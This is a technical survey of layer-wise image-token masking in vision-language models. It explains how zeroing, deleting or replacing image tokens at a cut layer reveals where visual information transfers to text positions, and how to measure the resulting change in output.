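# Layer-wise image-token masking: locating where vision-language models integrate visual information

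## How images reach the language model, and what layer-wise masking tests

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. The common design turns an image into a few hundred vectors the same size as the vectors that represent words, puts them in the input next to the text, and runs everything through one stack of layers. In layer-wise image-token masking, the experimenter keeps the image vectors (the image tokens) for the first few layers, removes them from all the later ones, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the visual information needed for the answer had already moved into the text vectors. Repeating the test with the cutoff after each layer shows roughly where that transfer is complete.

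The result matters to engineers because image tokens make up most of the input and require computation at every layer. It also matters to interpretability researchers, who want to know where an image starts to affect what the model writes.

### From picture to answer

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by combining an existing image encoder, CLIP, with an existing chat-tuned language model, Vicuna. Most of the masking studies use its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. An example from that paper can illustrate how the model works. The picture shows a man in a yellow shirt, and the user asks what colour the shirt is, requesting "a single word or phrase" as the answer.

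The encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The patches exchange information in the encoder's 24 layers, so the vector that comes out for a patch of shirt already reflects some of what surrounds it. A small network, the projector, then converts each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors, without merging or dropping any. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that in a LLaVA-1.5 with the larger, 13-billion-parameter language model, the projector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers.

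The language model can use these vectors because of how LLaVA was trained. Its developers first trained only the projector, on captioned images, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then trained the language model as well, on questions and instructions about images.

The language model receives one sequence made up of fixed system text, then the 576 image tokens, then the question. Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, count 35 system tokens and 135 question tokens in a typical input, so the image takes up 77% of it. The order matters for what follows. The developers of the original LLaVA randomly put the image before or after the first question during training, but the masking studies put it before the question.

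The sequence now passes through the decoder layers, of which the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32. At every position there is a hidden state, a vector that each layer adds to:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the position, $\ell$ the layer, $a$ the contribution of attention and $f$ the contribution of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention works across positions. Every position computes a query, a key and a value from its hidden state, compares its query with the keys of other positions, and receives a weighted sum of their values. For a single attention head, leaving out the output matrix:

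$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for a given position add up to 1. When position $i$ takes in the value of position $j$ in this way, researchers say that it "reads" position $j$.

Layer-wise masking relies on attention being the only connection between positions. Image information can therefore affect the answer only if a text position attends to an image position in at least one layer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) base their experiments on this fact in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

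The other is the condition $j \le i$, the causal order, which lets a position read itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The question tokens can therefore read the image tokens, but not the reverse. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, this means that the contents of the image tokens, at any layer, depend on the image and not on what the user asked. (They can also depend on the system text, but that is the same every time.) Asking about the shirt doesn't change the image tokens that cover it, so the model has to select the relevant visual information on the text side, through the queries of the question tokens and the tokens after them.

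The model runs in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the whole prompt goes through all the layers at once, and the software stores the keys and values of every position at every layer. The hidden state at the last position of the last layer, multiplied by an output matrix, gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the most probable one ("Yellow") is the prediction. In decoding, each newly generated token goes through the layers in turn and reads the stored keys and values. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, stress that a generated token keeps gathering information from the image positions at every layer during decoding too. A one-word answer depends almost entirely on prefill, but in a long description the model can read the image again at each word, so a mask has to apply in both phases.

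### Cutting the image off at layer k

*PlaM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the test using a cut layer $k$. Layers 1 to $k-1$ run normally. From layer $k$ to the last layer $L$, the test deletes the image positions from the keys and values, so that no token can read them. Other ways of removing them have different side effects. The test then compares the output with that of the unmasked run. The question tokens keep everything they picked up before the cut, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. With $k = 1$ the text never has access to the image, and with $k = L+1$ there is no mask. A sweep runs the test for every $k$ in between.

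When Shi and colleagues removed the image tokens at only one layer, the output often changed too little to interpret. A likely reason is that a text token that can't attend to the image tokens at layer 10 can still do so at layer 11. Masking the image tokens at layer $k$ and every layer after it blocks this later access.

Suppose a toy model has three layers and three positions: an image token that carries "red", a token from a question about colour, and the last position, where the model produces its answer. At layer 1, no information passes from the image to the text. At layer 2, the question token copies "red" from the image token. At layer 3, the last position copies "red" from the question token, and the model answers "red". Suppose also that the model's language prior, the answer it would give from the text alone, is "blue".

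| Cut layer k | Layers with access to the image | Effect of the mask | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | "red" never reaches the question token | blue |
| 2 | 1 | the copying at layer 2 cannot happen | blue |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | "red" is already at the question token | red |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | no mask | red |

The answer changes between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, and the copying happened at layer 2. So the first harmless cut comes one layer after the last layer where the answer depended on the image tokens. This one-layer offset is easy to get wrong when comparing papers, because some remove tokens "at" layer $k$ and others "after" it.

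Suppose the question token in the toy model instead copies "red" from the image at layer 1 and again at layer 2. The cut at $k = 2$ is then harmless, even though the unmasked model still reads the image at layer 2. A harmless cut therefore shows that later reading was unnecessary for this answer, but not that the model had stopped reading. In another variant, the last position reads the image token directly at layer 3 and needs information that it finds only there. The cut at $k = 3$ then spoils the answer, despite what the question token collected at layer 2. The "text positions" in this method must therefore include the position that produces the answer, because it can also read the image directly.

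### Transfer, use and readability

Papers on this subject describe visual information as "integrated", "fused" or "absorbed", words that cover at least three different events. Image content can enter the hidden states of text positions (transfer), later computation can use that content to determine the answer (use), and the right word can become decodable from a hidden state partway through the network (readability). In the toy model, transfer happens at layer 2, while use and readability both happen at layer 3. In a real model, the three events can happen many layers apart.

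Zhang and colleagues give the clearest picture of the order in which real models transfer and use image information. They took questions that LLaVA-type models already answered correctly and blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens at chosen layers. Their results suggest that transfer happens in two steps. In the lower layers, the question tokens take up general content from the whole image, and in the middle layers they take up content about the particular objects the question concerns. The models then use the combined information in the higher layers, where it moves from the question tokens to the last position. The answer word first appears there in lower case and is capitalised only later, so a recognisable answer can exist some layers before the output reaches its final form.

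Yin and colleagues also blocked attention from the question tokens to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and blocking it in the first five layers did the most damage. As a control, they instead blocked attention from random tokens to the image, which made little difference. They conclude that most of the transfer happens in the shallow layers, which is somewhat at odds with the second, mid-network step in Zhang and colleagues' account. The two groups used different datasets and measures, so this may not be a real conflict. Both results concern the transfer of image information to the question tokens.

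Whether a hidden state can be read as words is a separate question from whether its information has moved to other tokens. The usual tool for reading hidden states is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last and shows which words score highest. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains that this works for text because training on next-token prediction makes the hidden states move step by step towards the next word. The same paper calls it surprising that the lens also works on image tokens. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, LLaVA image tokens from the region of a plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, but to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. This can happen even if no text token ever attends to the image positions, so a readable image token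 is not evidence of transfer. Conversely, a text position can hold content in a form that the logit lens doesn't turn into a sensible word.

Layer-wise masking gives evidence about transfer, but it can't locate use or readability. Adding thirty idle layers to the toy model between the copying and the answer moves use and readability to layer 33, yet the sweep still changes between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. So if masking becomes harmless from, say, layer 16 of a 32-layer model, this is no reason to think that the model has worked out its answer by then. It may have all the visual information it needs and still have most of the computation left to do.

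Layer-wise masking compares final outputs, so it detects only the transfer that affects the answer. If the question token had copied both "red" and "round", but the user had asked only for the colour, masking at any layer would not reveal when "round" arrived. The test locates the layer where the transfer needed for a particular answer ends.

### Where the method came from

The technique of blocking attention to trace how information moves through a model comes from work on text. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model completes a sentence like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They introduced attention knockout, which sets chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity so that one position can't attend to another at certain layers. They blocked attention from the last position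 to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of several layers, and moved the window up through the layers of two GPT models. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence reduced it by 35 to 45%, at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues note that knockout tests where information propagates, not where it is located, and this also applies to later methods based on it.

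Masking a layer and all later ones, rather than a window of layers, also seems to have appeared first in text-only models. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) is at least a close precursor. Sia, Mueller and Duh gave models a few example translations, then hid the examples from a certain layer onward. For Llama-7B, translation quality stopped improving once the examples remained visible up to around layers 13 to 15 of 32 (a bit later for English into French). As a control, they hid the whole input, including the sentence to translate. This still reduced quality when the masking began much later in the network, so the early plateau was specific to the examples.

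For images, the motive was to reduce computation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, noticed that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive very little attention after the first two layers. In those later layers, an average image token got 0.21% of the attention that an average system-prompt token got, compared with 50% in the first two. They suggested that image content collects early in a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, which is a transfer hypothesis. Their method, FastV, drops the image tokens that receive the least attention. Dropping half of the image tokens after layer 2 (cut layer 3 in the numbering used above) lowered the 7B model's average score on four benchmarks from 69.8 to 69.7.

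The 50% result mostly shows that neighbouring patches repeat each other, though it is often taken as a sign that images stop mattering after layer 2. When Chen and colleagues dropped a random half of the image tokens before the first layer, before any transfer could have taken place, the average was still 69.0. When they dropped 90% after layer 2, it fell to 55.2, so the later layers were still getting something from the image tokens. Separating redundancy from transfer requires removing all the image tokens at once. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this two months after Chen and colleagues, again to save computation, in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*. Shi and colleagues then used the same kind of removal to study what different layers do, and Wang and colleagues, who cite them for it, ran it at every cut layer.

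## Choosing how to remove the image tokens

Masking the image from layer 16 onward can mean overwriting the image vectors with zeros, deleting them, or replacing them with another picture's vectors. All three remove the image, but some also change how the text tokens attend to one another, which can itself alter the answer.

In the formulas below, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image positions, $k$ is the cut layer, and $h_j^{k-1}$ is position $j$'s hidden state at the input to layer $k$. The attention logit $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, before the softmax.

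### Removing keys and values, or whole positions

Under key-value removal, the operation that *PlaM* uses, the image tokens stay in the sequence, and at every layer from $k$ on a position $i$ receives

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i,\; j \notin \mathcal{I}} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i,\; m \notin \mathcal{I}} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over text positions only, so the text weights add up to 1.

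```
for layer in 1..L:
    q, K, V = project(h)
    if layer >= k:
        drop the image rows from K and V,
        and the image columns from the causal mask
    h = finish_layer(h, attention(q, K, V))
```

Attention knockout achieves the same result by setting the attention-mask entries for image tokens to $-\infty$. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the softmax distributes all the weight among the text positions. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, applied this mask to vision-language models from a chosen layer onward. Usefully, the experimenter can choose which positions to block from attending to the image, for example only the question tokens.

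Layer numbering can be inconsistent even within one paper. Wang and colleagues write the masking condition as $\ell > k$ in their method section, but caption their results "from layer k onward". The caption fits their sweep better, because they use $k = L+1$ for the unmasked model, whereas under $\ell > k$ the model would already be unmasked at $k = L$.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, delete the image positions altogether. After a layer $l_c$, they keep only the text rows of the hidden states:

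$$H \leftarrow H[\mathcal{T}], \qquad \mathcal{T} = \text{all positions not in } \mathcal{I}$$

In the numbering used here, their cut layer is $k = l_c + 1$.

```
for layer in 1..L:
    if layer == k:
        h            = h[text]
        position_ids = position_ids[text]
        causal_mask  = causal_mask[text, text]
    h = run_layer(h, position_ids, causal_mask)
```

Deleting the image tokens can also change the positions of the question tokens, which is easy to overlook. LLaVA and most of its successors use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention logit depends on the distance between the two tokens. In the typical input from the previous section, 35 system tokens are followed by 576 image tokens and 135 question tokens. Counting from zero, the first question token is at position 611, which is 577 places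 after the last system token. If the software renumbers the sequence after the deletion, this token moves to position 35, immediately after the system tokens. Every question token is then 576 places closer to the system tokens than it was in the layers before the cut. *HiDrop* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) warns about this misalignment and avoids it by giving each token a position number at the input, which the token keeps when others are removed.

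The same problem recurs during decoding. Layers before the cut have 746 stored keys and values, while later layers have 170. The first generated token needs position 746 in every layer, but software that infers the next position from the length of a shortened cache would give it position 170. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues restrict the cache positions and positional embeddings in the same way as the hidden states, "to preserve autoregressive and attention structure".

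If the remaining tokens keep their original positions, deletion and key-value removal give the same answer, apart from rounding. Under key-value removal, the image tokens still pass through the later layers, but no text token attends to them, so this computation doesn't affect the answer. Deletion skips it. Results from the two methods are therefore comparable if both remove the image tokens at the same layer.

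### What zeroing does to attention

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, remove visual information by setting the features of the image tokens to zero at a chosen layer:

$$h_j^{k-1} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for } j \in \mathcal{I}$$

```
for layer in 1..L:
    if layer == k:
        h[image] = 0
    h = run_layer(h)
```

Zeroing the image tokens is the simplest operation to program, but the tokens stay in the sequence and still take part in the softmax.

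A LLaMA-type layer first normalises each hidden state by dividing it by its root-mean-square size (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and multiplying it by learned scales. A zero vector stays zero. The layer then multiplies the result by the key and value matrices. If the model has no attention biases, meaning that it adds no constant vectors at this step, the key and the value are also zero, and rotating a zero key changes nothing. The logit of a zeroed token is therefore $q_i \cdot 0 / \sqrt{d} = 0$ for any query. A logit of 0 doesn't mean no attention, because the softmax exponentiates it and $\exp(0) = 1$. With $N$ zeroed tokens, a later text position receives

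$$a_i = \frac{\sum_{j \notin \mathcal{I}} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \notin \mathcal{I}} \exp(s_{ij}) + N}$$

The zeroed tokens add nothing to the numerator and $N$ to the denominator.

Suppose a question token can read 40 text keys, each with a logit of 2, and 576 zeroed image tokens. The text keys contribute $40 \times e^2 \approx 296$ to the denominator and the zeroed tokens contribute 576. The text keeps $296/872$, or about 34%, of the attention, and the other 66% goes to tokens whose value is zero. Under key-value removal the text would keep 100%. So zeroing shrinks everything the question token takes in from other text, and from itself, to about a third of the size it has under key-value removal. If the answer changes, this may be the reason, and not the missing image. (The section on damage caused by the mask takes up the evidence for this.)

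The size of the loss depends on the logits:

| Logit of each of the 40 text keys | Text share after zeroing | Text share after key-value removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 | 91% | 100% |

Adding a constant to all of a softmax's logits doesn't change its output, so the three rows have exactly the same attention pattern when the image keys are removed. If the image tokens are zeroed instead, they stay in the sum with a fixed logit of 0, and the rows differ widely. The damage from zeroing can therefore vary across heads and layers for reasons unrelated to vision. A head loses less if it has an attention sink, a token that draws much attention but contributes little content. Adding one such text key with a logit of 8 to the example raises the text share from 34% to 85%.

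This arithmetic holds only at layer $k$, unless the experimenter zeroes the image positions again at every later layer. A zeroed position has a zero query, so it gives equal weight to every position it can attend to. The first image position averages the values of the 35 system tokens and its own zero value, then adds the result to its zero hidden state. However small that vector is, the next normalisation scales it up to the usual size. From layer $k+1$ on, the model therefore has 576 image positions with ordinary keys and values, all holding much the same mixture of information from the system tokens.

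Image information can't return to the image positions after their hidden states are zeroed, because each position can only receive content from itself, from other zeroed image positions, and from the system text before it, which never had access to the image. Zeroing the hidden states once therefore removes the image from layer $k$ and all later layers. Masking attention only at layer $k$ doesn't do this, because layer $k+1$ computes new keys and values from the intact image hidden states.

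Song and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the layer where they masked depends on visual input. But if the zeros pass on to the next layer, as in the operation above, each point on their curve measures the accuracy lost when that layer and all later ones receive no image information.

### Models with attention biases

Qwen2.5, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL, adds bias vectors when it computes keys and values. A zeroed token therefore still has a nonzero key, $b_K$ rotated for its position, and a nonzero value, $b_V$.

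The value bias is harmless. Every token's value contains the same $b_V$, and the attention weights add up to 1, so each position receives exactly one $b_V$ whether or not the image tokens are zero. The content that the text tokens add to this bias still shrinks.

The key bias does make a difference. Without rotation, it would add the same amount to every logit, because text keys contain it too, and would cancel out. Rotation makes its contribution depend on distance, so a zeroed token's logit is no longer 0 and varies with the positions of the query and the token. The 34% from the example doesn't apply to such a model, and the loss could be larger or smaller. The practical solution is to add up the attention weights on the zeroed positions at layer $k$ and report the total with the result.

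### Replacing the tokens instead of removing them

A replacement keeps 576 plausible vectors in place, so the text tokens still have about as much to attend to as before. The neutral version uses an average:

$$h_j^{k-1} \leftarrow \mu^{k-1} \quad \text{for } j \in \mathcal{I}$$

```
mu = mean of h[image] entering layer k, over many other images
for layer in 1..L:
    if layer == k:
        h[image] = mu
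    h = run_layer(h)
```

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* describes a narrower version, which replaces only the tokens on one object, in some runs with their neighbours, with an average token. It measures how often the model then misidentifies an object it had identified correctly. When masking the whole image, the mean should come from other pictures, because the mean over the same picture's tokens can still reveal its general colour or type of scene. It should also come from the layer being masked, since hidden states change with depth. Even then, all 576 image tokens become the same vector, which no real image produces.

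Another image's tokens avoid that problem. Shi and colleagues replace the vision tokens $U^{(k)}$ at layer $k$ with a set $\tilde{U}^{(k)}$ from a second image, by editing the stored keys and values of that layer during decoding. To turn this into an onward mask, the experimenter replaces the hidden states once, on the way into layer $k$:

$$h_j^{k-1} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_j^{k-1} \quad \text{for } j \in \mathcal{I}$$

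```
donor = hidden states entering layer k, from a run on the second image
for layer in 1..L:
    if layer == k:
        h[image] = donor[image]
    h = run_layer(h)
```

The two images must produce the same number of tokens in the same layout. Image tokens don't depend on the question, so one set of stored donor vectors can be reused for every question about the original picture.

The drawback of a swap is that it gives the model wrong visual evidence instead of none. Suppose the original shirt is yellow and the donor's shirt is green. If the answer switches to "green", the layers from $k$ on could still take a colour from the image tokens and let it override what the text had collected. But those layers may not have needed the image tokens, since with the image removed the model might have answered "yellow" from what the question tokens already held. A swap can therefore put the end of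 visual influence at a later layer than removal does.

Ghosh and colleagues use another replacement that keeps the image available to the text tokens throughout. They combine image tokens from an early layer with text tokens from a later one and run the mixture through the remaining layers. This tests whether the layers in between needed to keep processing the image tokens.

### Masking during prefill and during decoding

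All the operations so far start in prefill. An experimenter can also wait until the model has begun to answer and then delete the image entries from the stored keys and values. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) test both approaches separately in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. To study depth, they drop the image tokens before the cut layer, so that layer and the later ones never store keys or values for them. To study timing, they let the prompt run normally, then delete the image entries from every layer at a chosen generation step.

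Deleting the image tokens during decoding doesn't remove the information that the question tokens already took from them in prefill. In the toy model of the previous section, the question token still contains "red". The deletion also can't change the first answer token, which the model computes at the end of prefill. For a one-token answer, a mask that starts with decoding therefore gives a perfectly flat curve over all cut layers, regardless of where the model integrated the image.

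Kaduri and colleagues measured how much image information the question tokens hold. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs, then compared the objects in each masked run's description with those in the description produced without masking. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 if the two lists of objects are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Scores levelled off at about 0.8, mainly because the language model that compared the lists didn't reliably identify whether two objects were the same. The score was still 0.4 when only the generated tokens lost access to the image, at all layers, but it was zero when the prompt tokens lost access and the generated tokens kept it.

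The contrast can be sharper for short answers. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) set the masks for the question and for the answer independently in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking the image from the generated tokens, or from the tokens that open the model's turn, caused no observed loss at any cut layer they tried. Blocking it from the question tokens did cause a loss, unless the block started late in the network. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that blocking the last prompt token's access to the image at all layers had almost no effect, while blocking the other text tokens' access had the biggest effect.

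Some of the drops in that last study were much smaller, possibly because the experiment left special tokens in the prompt unblocked and these carried visual information past the mask. Osaka and colleagues deliberately leave a similar path open. When they show the image in an earlier turn, they block only the current question's access to it, so the earlier turn's text keeps the information it took from the image. Layer-wise masking therefore has to block access to the image from every text position after it, including separators and the tokens that open the model's turn.

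In longer answers, the decoding mask does have an effect. In Sammani and Deligiannis's experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.0% on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. Removing the image from all layers after 50 generated tokens lowered the score to 64.2%. Removing it from prefill onward, starting 15 layers before the last, lowered the score to 57.2%, even though the earlier layers still had access to the image throughout. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers, because by the fiftieth token the model had already processed the prompt with the image and generated part of its reasoning. But it does show that when a mask starts can matter more than how many layers it covers.

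It is also a mistake to mask the image tokens only during prefill. An attention mask leaves the image keys in the cache, so it needs a new row for each generated token. Without these rows, the model can attend to the image at every layer when it generates the second token of the answer. Deleting the image entries from the cache at layer $k$ and every later layer avoids this, because those layers then have no image entries to attend to.

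### Models that take in the image more than once

LLaVA feeds the image into the language model only at the input. Some other designs supply it repeatedly, so masking it once may not be enough.

In cross-attention models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision, the image tokens never join the text sequence. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, give the general form with a learned gate $\tanh(\alpha_\ell)$:

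$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \tanh(\alpha_\ell)\,\mathrm{CA}(h_\ell, Z_\ell, Z_\ell)$$

Here CA is an attention step in which text queries attend to keys and values computed from $Z_\ell$, the encoder's output after a projection specific to layer $\ell$. A second gated step, a feed-forward network, follows. There are no image hidden states to zero or delete, and blocking one CA step does not change the image features supplied to the next. Onward masking means omitting the CA term in every block from $k$ on. It is better to keep the feed-forward step, because it also processes the text.

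Setting all the image logits to $-\infty$ is an unsafe substitute because the cross-attention step has no other keys, which leaves the softmax undefined. If the software uses a very large negative number instead, all the logits become practically equal, and the text receives an even average of the whole image. The spacing of the blocks also limits the resolution of a sweep. Suharitdamrong and colleagues test one version with a block at every layer and one with a block every four layers. In the second, moving the cut within the gap between two blocks changes nothing, so the curve has steps four layers wide.

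They also test a design that inserts $Z_\ell$ directly into the keys and values of the ordinary attention layers. Key-value removal works as usual in this design and again applies at every layer from $k$ on.

Qwen3-VL is harder to classify, because its image tokens do sit in the text sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) explains that the model also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, a method adapted from an earlier model, DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the features are added to the outputs of those layers. The original DeepStack adds features to the outputs of its first four layers, and Granite Vision has seven later entries.

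Setting the image tokens of Qwen3-VL to zero at the input doesn't show what the model answers without the image, because the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3 each receive new image features, and text tokens can attend to them from layer 2 on. Zeroing at the input to layer 2 or 3 has the same flaw. A single zeroing removes all the image features only from $k = 4$ on. Key-value removal from layer $k$ on works at any depth, because text tokens can't attend to the positions where the new features arrive. Deletion also works, provided that the code skips the later additions, whose positions no longer exist.

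Results from Du and colleagues show how large this leak can be. On questions about object attributes in photographs, DeepStack answered 79.50% correctly with all its image inputs, and at least 76.05% with either the input tokens or all the later features set to zero. So zeroing this model's input, the obvious way to hide the picture, lowers its accuracy by at most 3.45 percentage points. The leak may be smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, where recolouring an object only in the later features changed none of the answers about its colour, while recolouring it only in the input tokens changed 65 to 74% of them. But the later features have more influence when the input is poor. In the 32B model, later features that showed stripes in a conflicting direction changed 20% of the answers about the stripes when the input image was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. A zeroed input is an extreme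 case of a poor one, so image information may still get through the later features despite the colour result.

The table lists the operations for a model that takes the image in its text sequence, with the cross-attention case at the end.

| Operation | What it removes | What it disturbs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the hidden states at layer k | The image from layer k on, unless the model adds image features later | Blank tokens take attention away from the text; the amount depends on the logits and on key biases | To reproduce earlier results, with the attention on zeroed positions reported |
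| Key-value removal at every layer from k on | All access to the image from layer k on | Text tokens share the attention that the image used to receive | As the default for a sweep, also in DeepStack-type models |
| Deleting the positions from layer k on | The same | The same, plus distances between tokens if the software renumbers them | For long sweeps, where the saved computation matters |
| Replacing with a mean vector | What distinguishes this image from others | Many identical tokens, unlike any real image | To check whether an effect comes from the loss of keys |
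| Replacing with another image's tokens | This image's content | Adds conflicting visual evidence | To see whether later layers can still change the answer |
| Key-value removal during decoding only | Access by generated tokens | Leaves what the prompt absorbed, and the first answer token, unchanged | To study rereading in long answers |
| Leaving out cross-attention from layer k on | Image input to the later blocks | The feed-forward step after each block runs on a changed input | For Llama 3.2-Vision and similar models |

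## Choosing how to measure the change in output

A sweep produces one masked output per cut layer, and the shape of the curve depends on how the experimenter compares each masked output with the unmasked one. Many recent sweeps report only accuracy, which can stay flat even when the model's probabilities change a lot.

### Six measures on one example

Suppose the shirt is yellow and a model can answer the question about it with "yellow", "blue" or "green". Without a mask, the model gives these answers the probabilities $P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05)$. With the image masked from layer $k$ on, it gives them $Q = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$.

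The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.15\ln 0.375 + 0.05\ln 0.5 = 0.194$ nats, or 0.280 bits. It equals the average drop in log-probability that the mask causes for answers drawn from the unmasked model. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, gives 0.227 nats.

The two directions give similar values here, but they can differ a lot. If the unmasked model assigns 99.9% probability to "yellow" and 0.1% to "blue", and the masked model assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.69 nats from unmasked to masked and 2.76 nats from masked to unmasked. The second value is larger because the masked model puts half its probability on an answer to which the unmasked model gives only 0.1%. Either direction is defensible, but a paper has to state which one it uses. The rest of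 this section uses unmasked to masked.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It gives 0.051 nats in the example and can never exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a single item can't dominate an average as easily. (A Jensen-Shannon curve over layers isn't always a masking result. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the word predictions of neighbouring layers within one unmasked run, which is a different quantity.)

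Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac12(0.30+0.25+0.05) = 0.30$. It is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the share of the probability that has moved to other answers, here 30%.

The change in the answer's log-probability depends only on the correct answer's probability, and here it is $\ln 0.50 - \ln 0.80 = -0.47$. Unlike the divergences, it has a sign, so it can show that a mask helped. But it misses shifts in probability among the wrong answers. If the mask had swapped the probabilities of "blue" and "green" and left "yellow" at 0.80, the log-probability would not have changed, while the KL divergence would have been 0.11 nats.

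The last two measures depend only on the top answer, which is "yellow" in both runs. The rate of changed answers is the share of questions on which the masked and unmasked top answers differ, so this question isn't counted as changed. Accuracy on this question is also the same in both runs.

| Measure | In the example | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, unmasked to masked | 0.194 nats | Any loss of probability on answers the model favoured | Whether the change helped or hurt |
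| Jensen-Shannon | 0.051 nats | The same, symmetrically and with an upper limit | Differences between very large changes |
| Total variation | 0.30 | How much probability moved | Large relative changes in rare answers |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −0.47 | Gain or loss on that answer | Shifts among the other answers |
| Rate of changed answers | no change | Any switch of the top answer | Loss of confidence without a switch |
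| Accuracy | no change | Switches between right and wrong | Loss of confidence, switches between wrong answers, and gains and losses that cancel |

Top-answer measures can also exaggerate small changes. If the unmasked model gives two answers probabilities of 49% and 47% and the mask swaps them, the top answer changes although the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats. Divergences respond to differences in wording, so a mask that makes the model write "yellow" instead of "Yellow" can produce a large KL divergence without any loss of visual information. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the options, rescaled to add up to 1.

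Accuracy is still worth reporting because it is the only one of the six measures that shows whether the model gets more questions wrong. However, it is often the only measure used. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced image-specific computation with averages in every layer from a chosen one to the last, and recorded only the drop in accuracy. *Find the Fungible* (2026) also uses benchmark scores to locate the harmless cut.

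Recent sweeps that do report changes in probability tend to intervene on one layer at a time. *ShortV* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the image tokens skip one layer's update but kept them readable, and measured the resulting KL divergence on 2,000 captioning and question-answering items. *DVTR-KD* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the image tokens' values to zero in one layer and measured the drop in the reference answer's log-probability. Both found the largest effects at intermediate layers. Single-layer tests don't show where transfer is complete, but both measures would work unchanged in an onward sweep.

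### Scaling against a run without the image

A divergence of 0.194 nats means little on its own. If hiding the image from the start changes the output by 0.97 nats, the later cut has 20% of the effect of never seeing the image. If hiding it from the start changes the output by 0.20 nats, the later cut has nearly the full effect. Writing $D(k)$ for the divergence at cut layer $k$, the scaled measure is

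$$R(k) = \frac{D(k)}{D(1)}$$

The measure is 1 at $k=1$ and 0 at $k=L+1$, where nothing is masked. It can exceed 1 in between, because a partly transferred image can move the output further from the unmasked output than no image at all.

The no-image run should use the same masking operation as the rest of the sweep. Deleting the image from the prompt also changes the distances between text tokens, and a blank image still has content that the text tokens can attend to.

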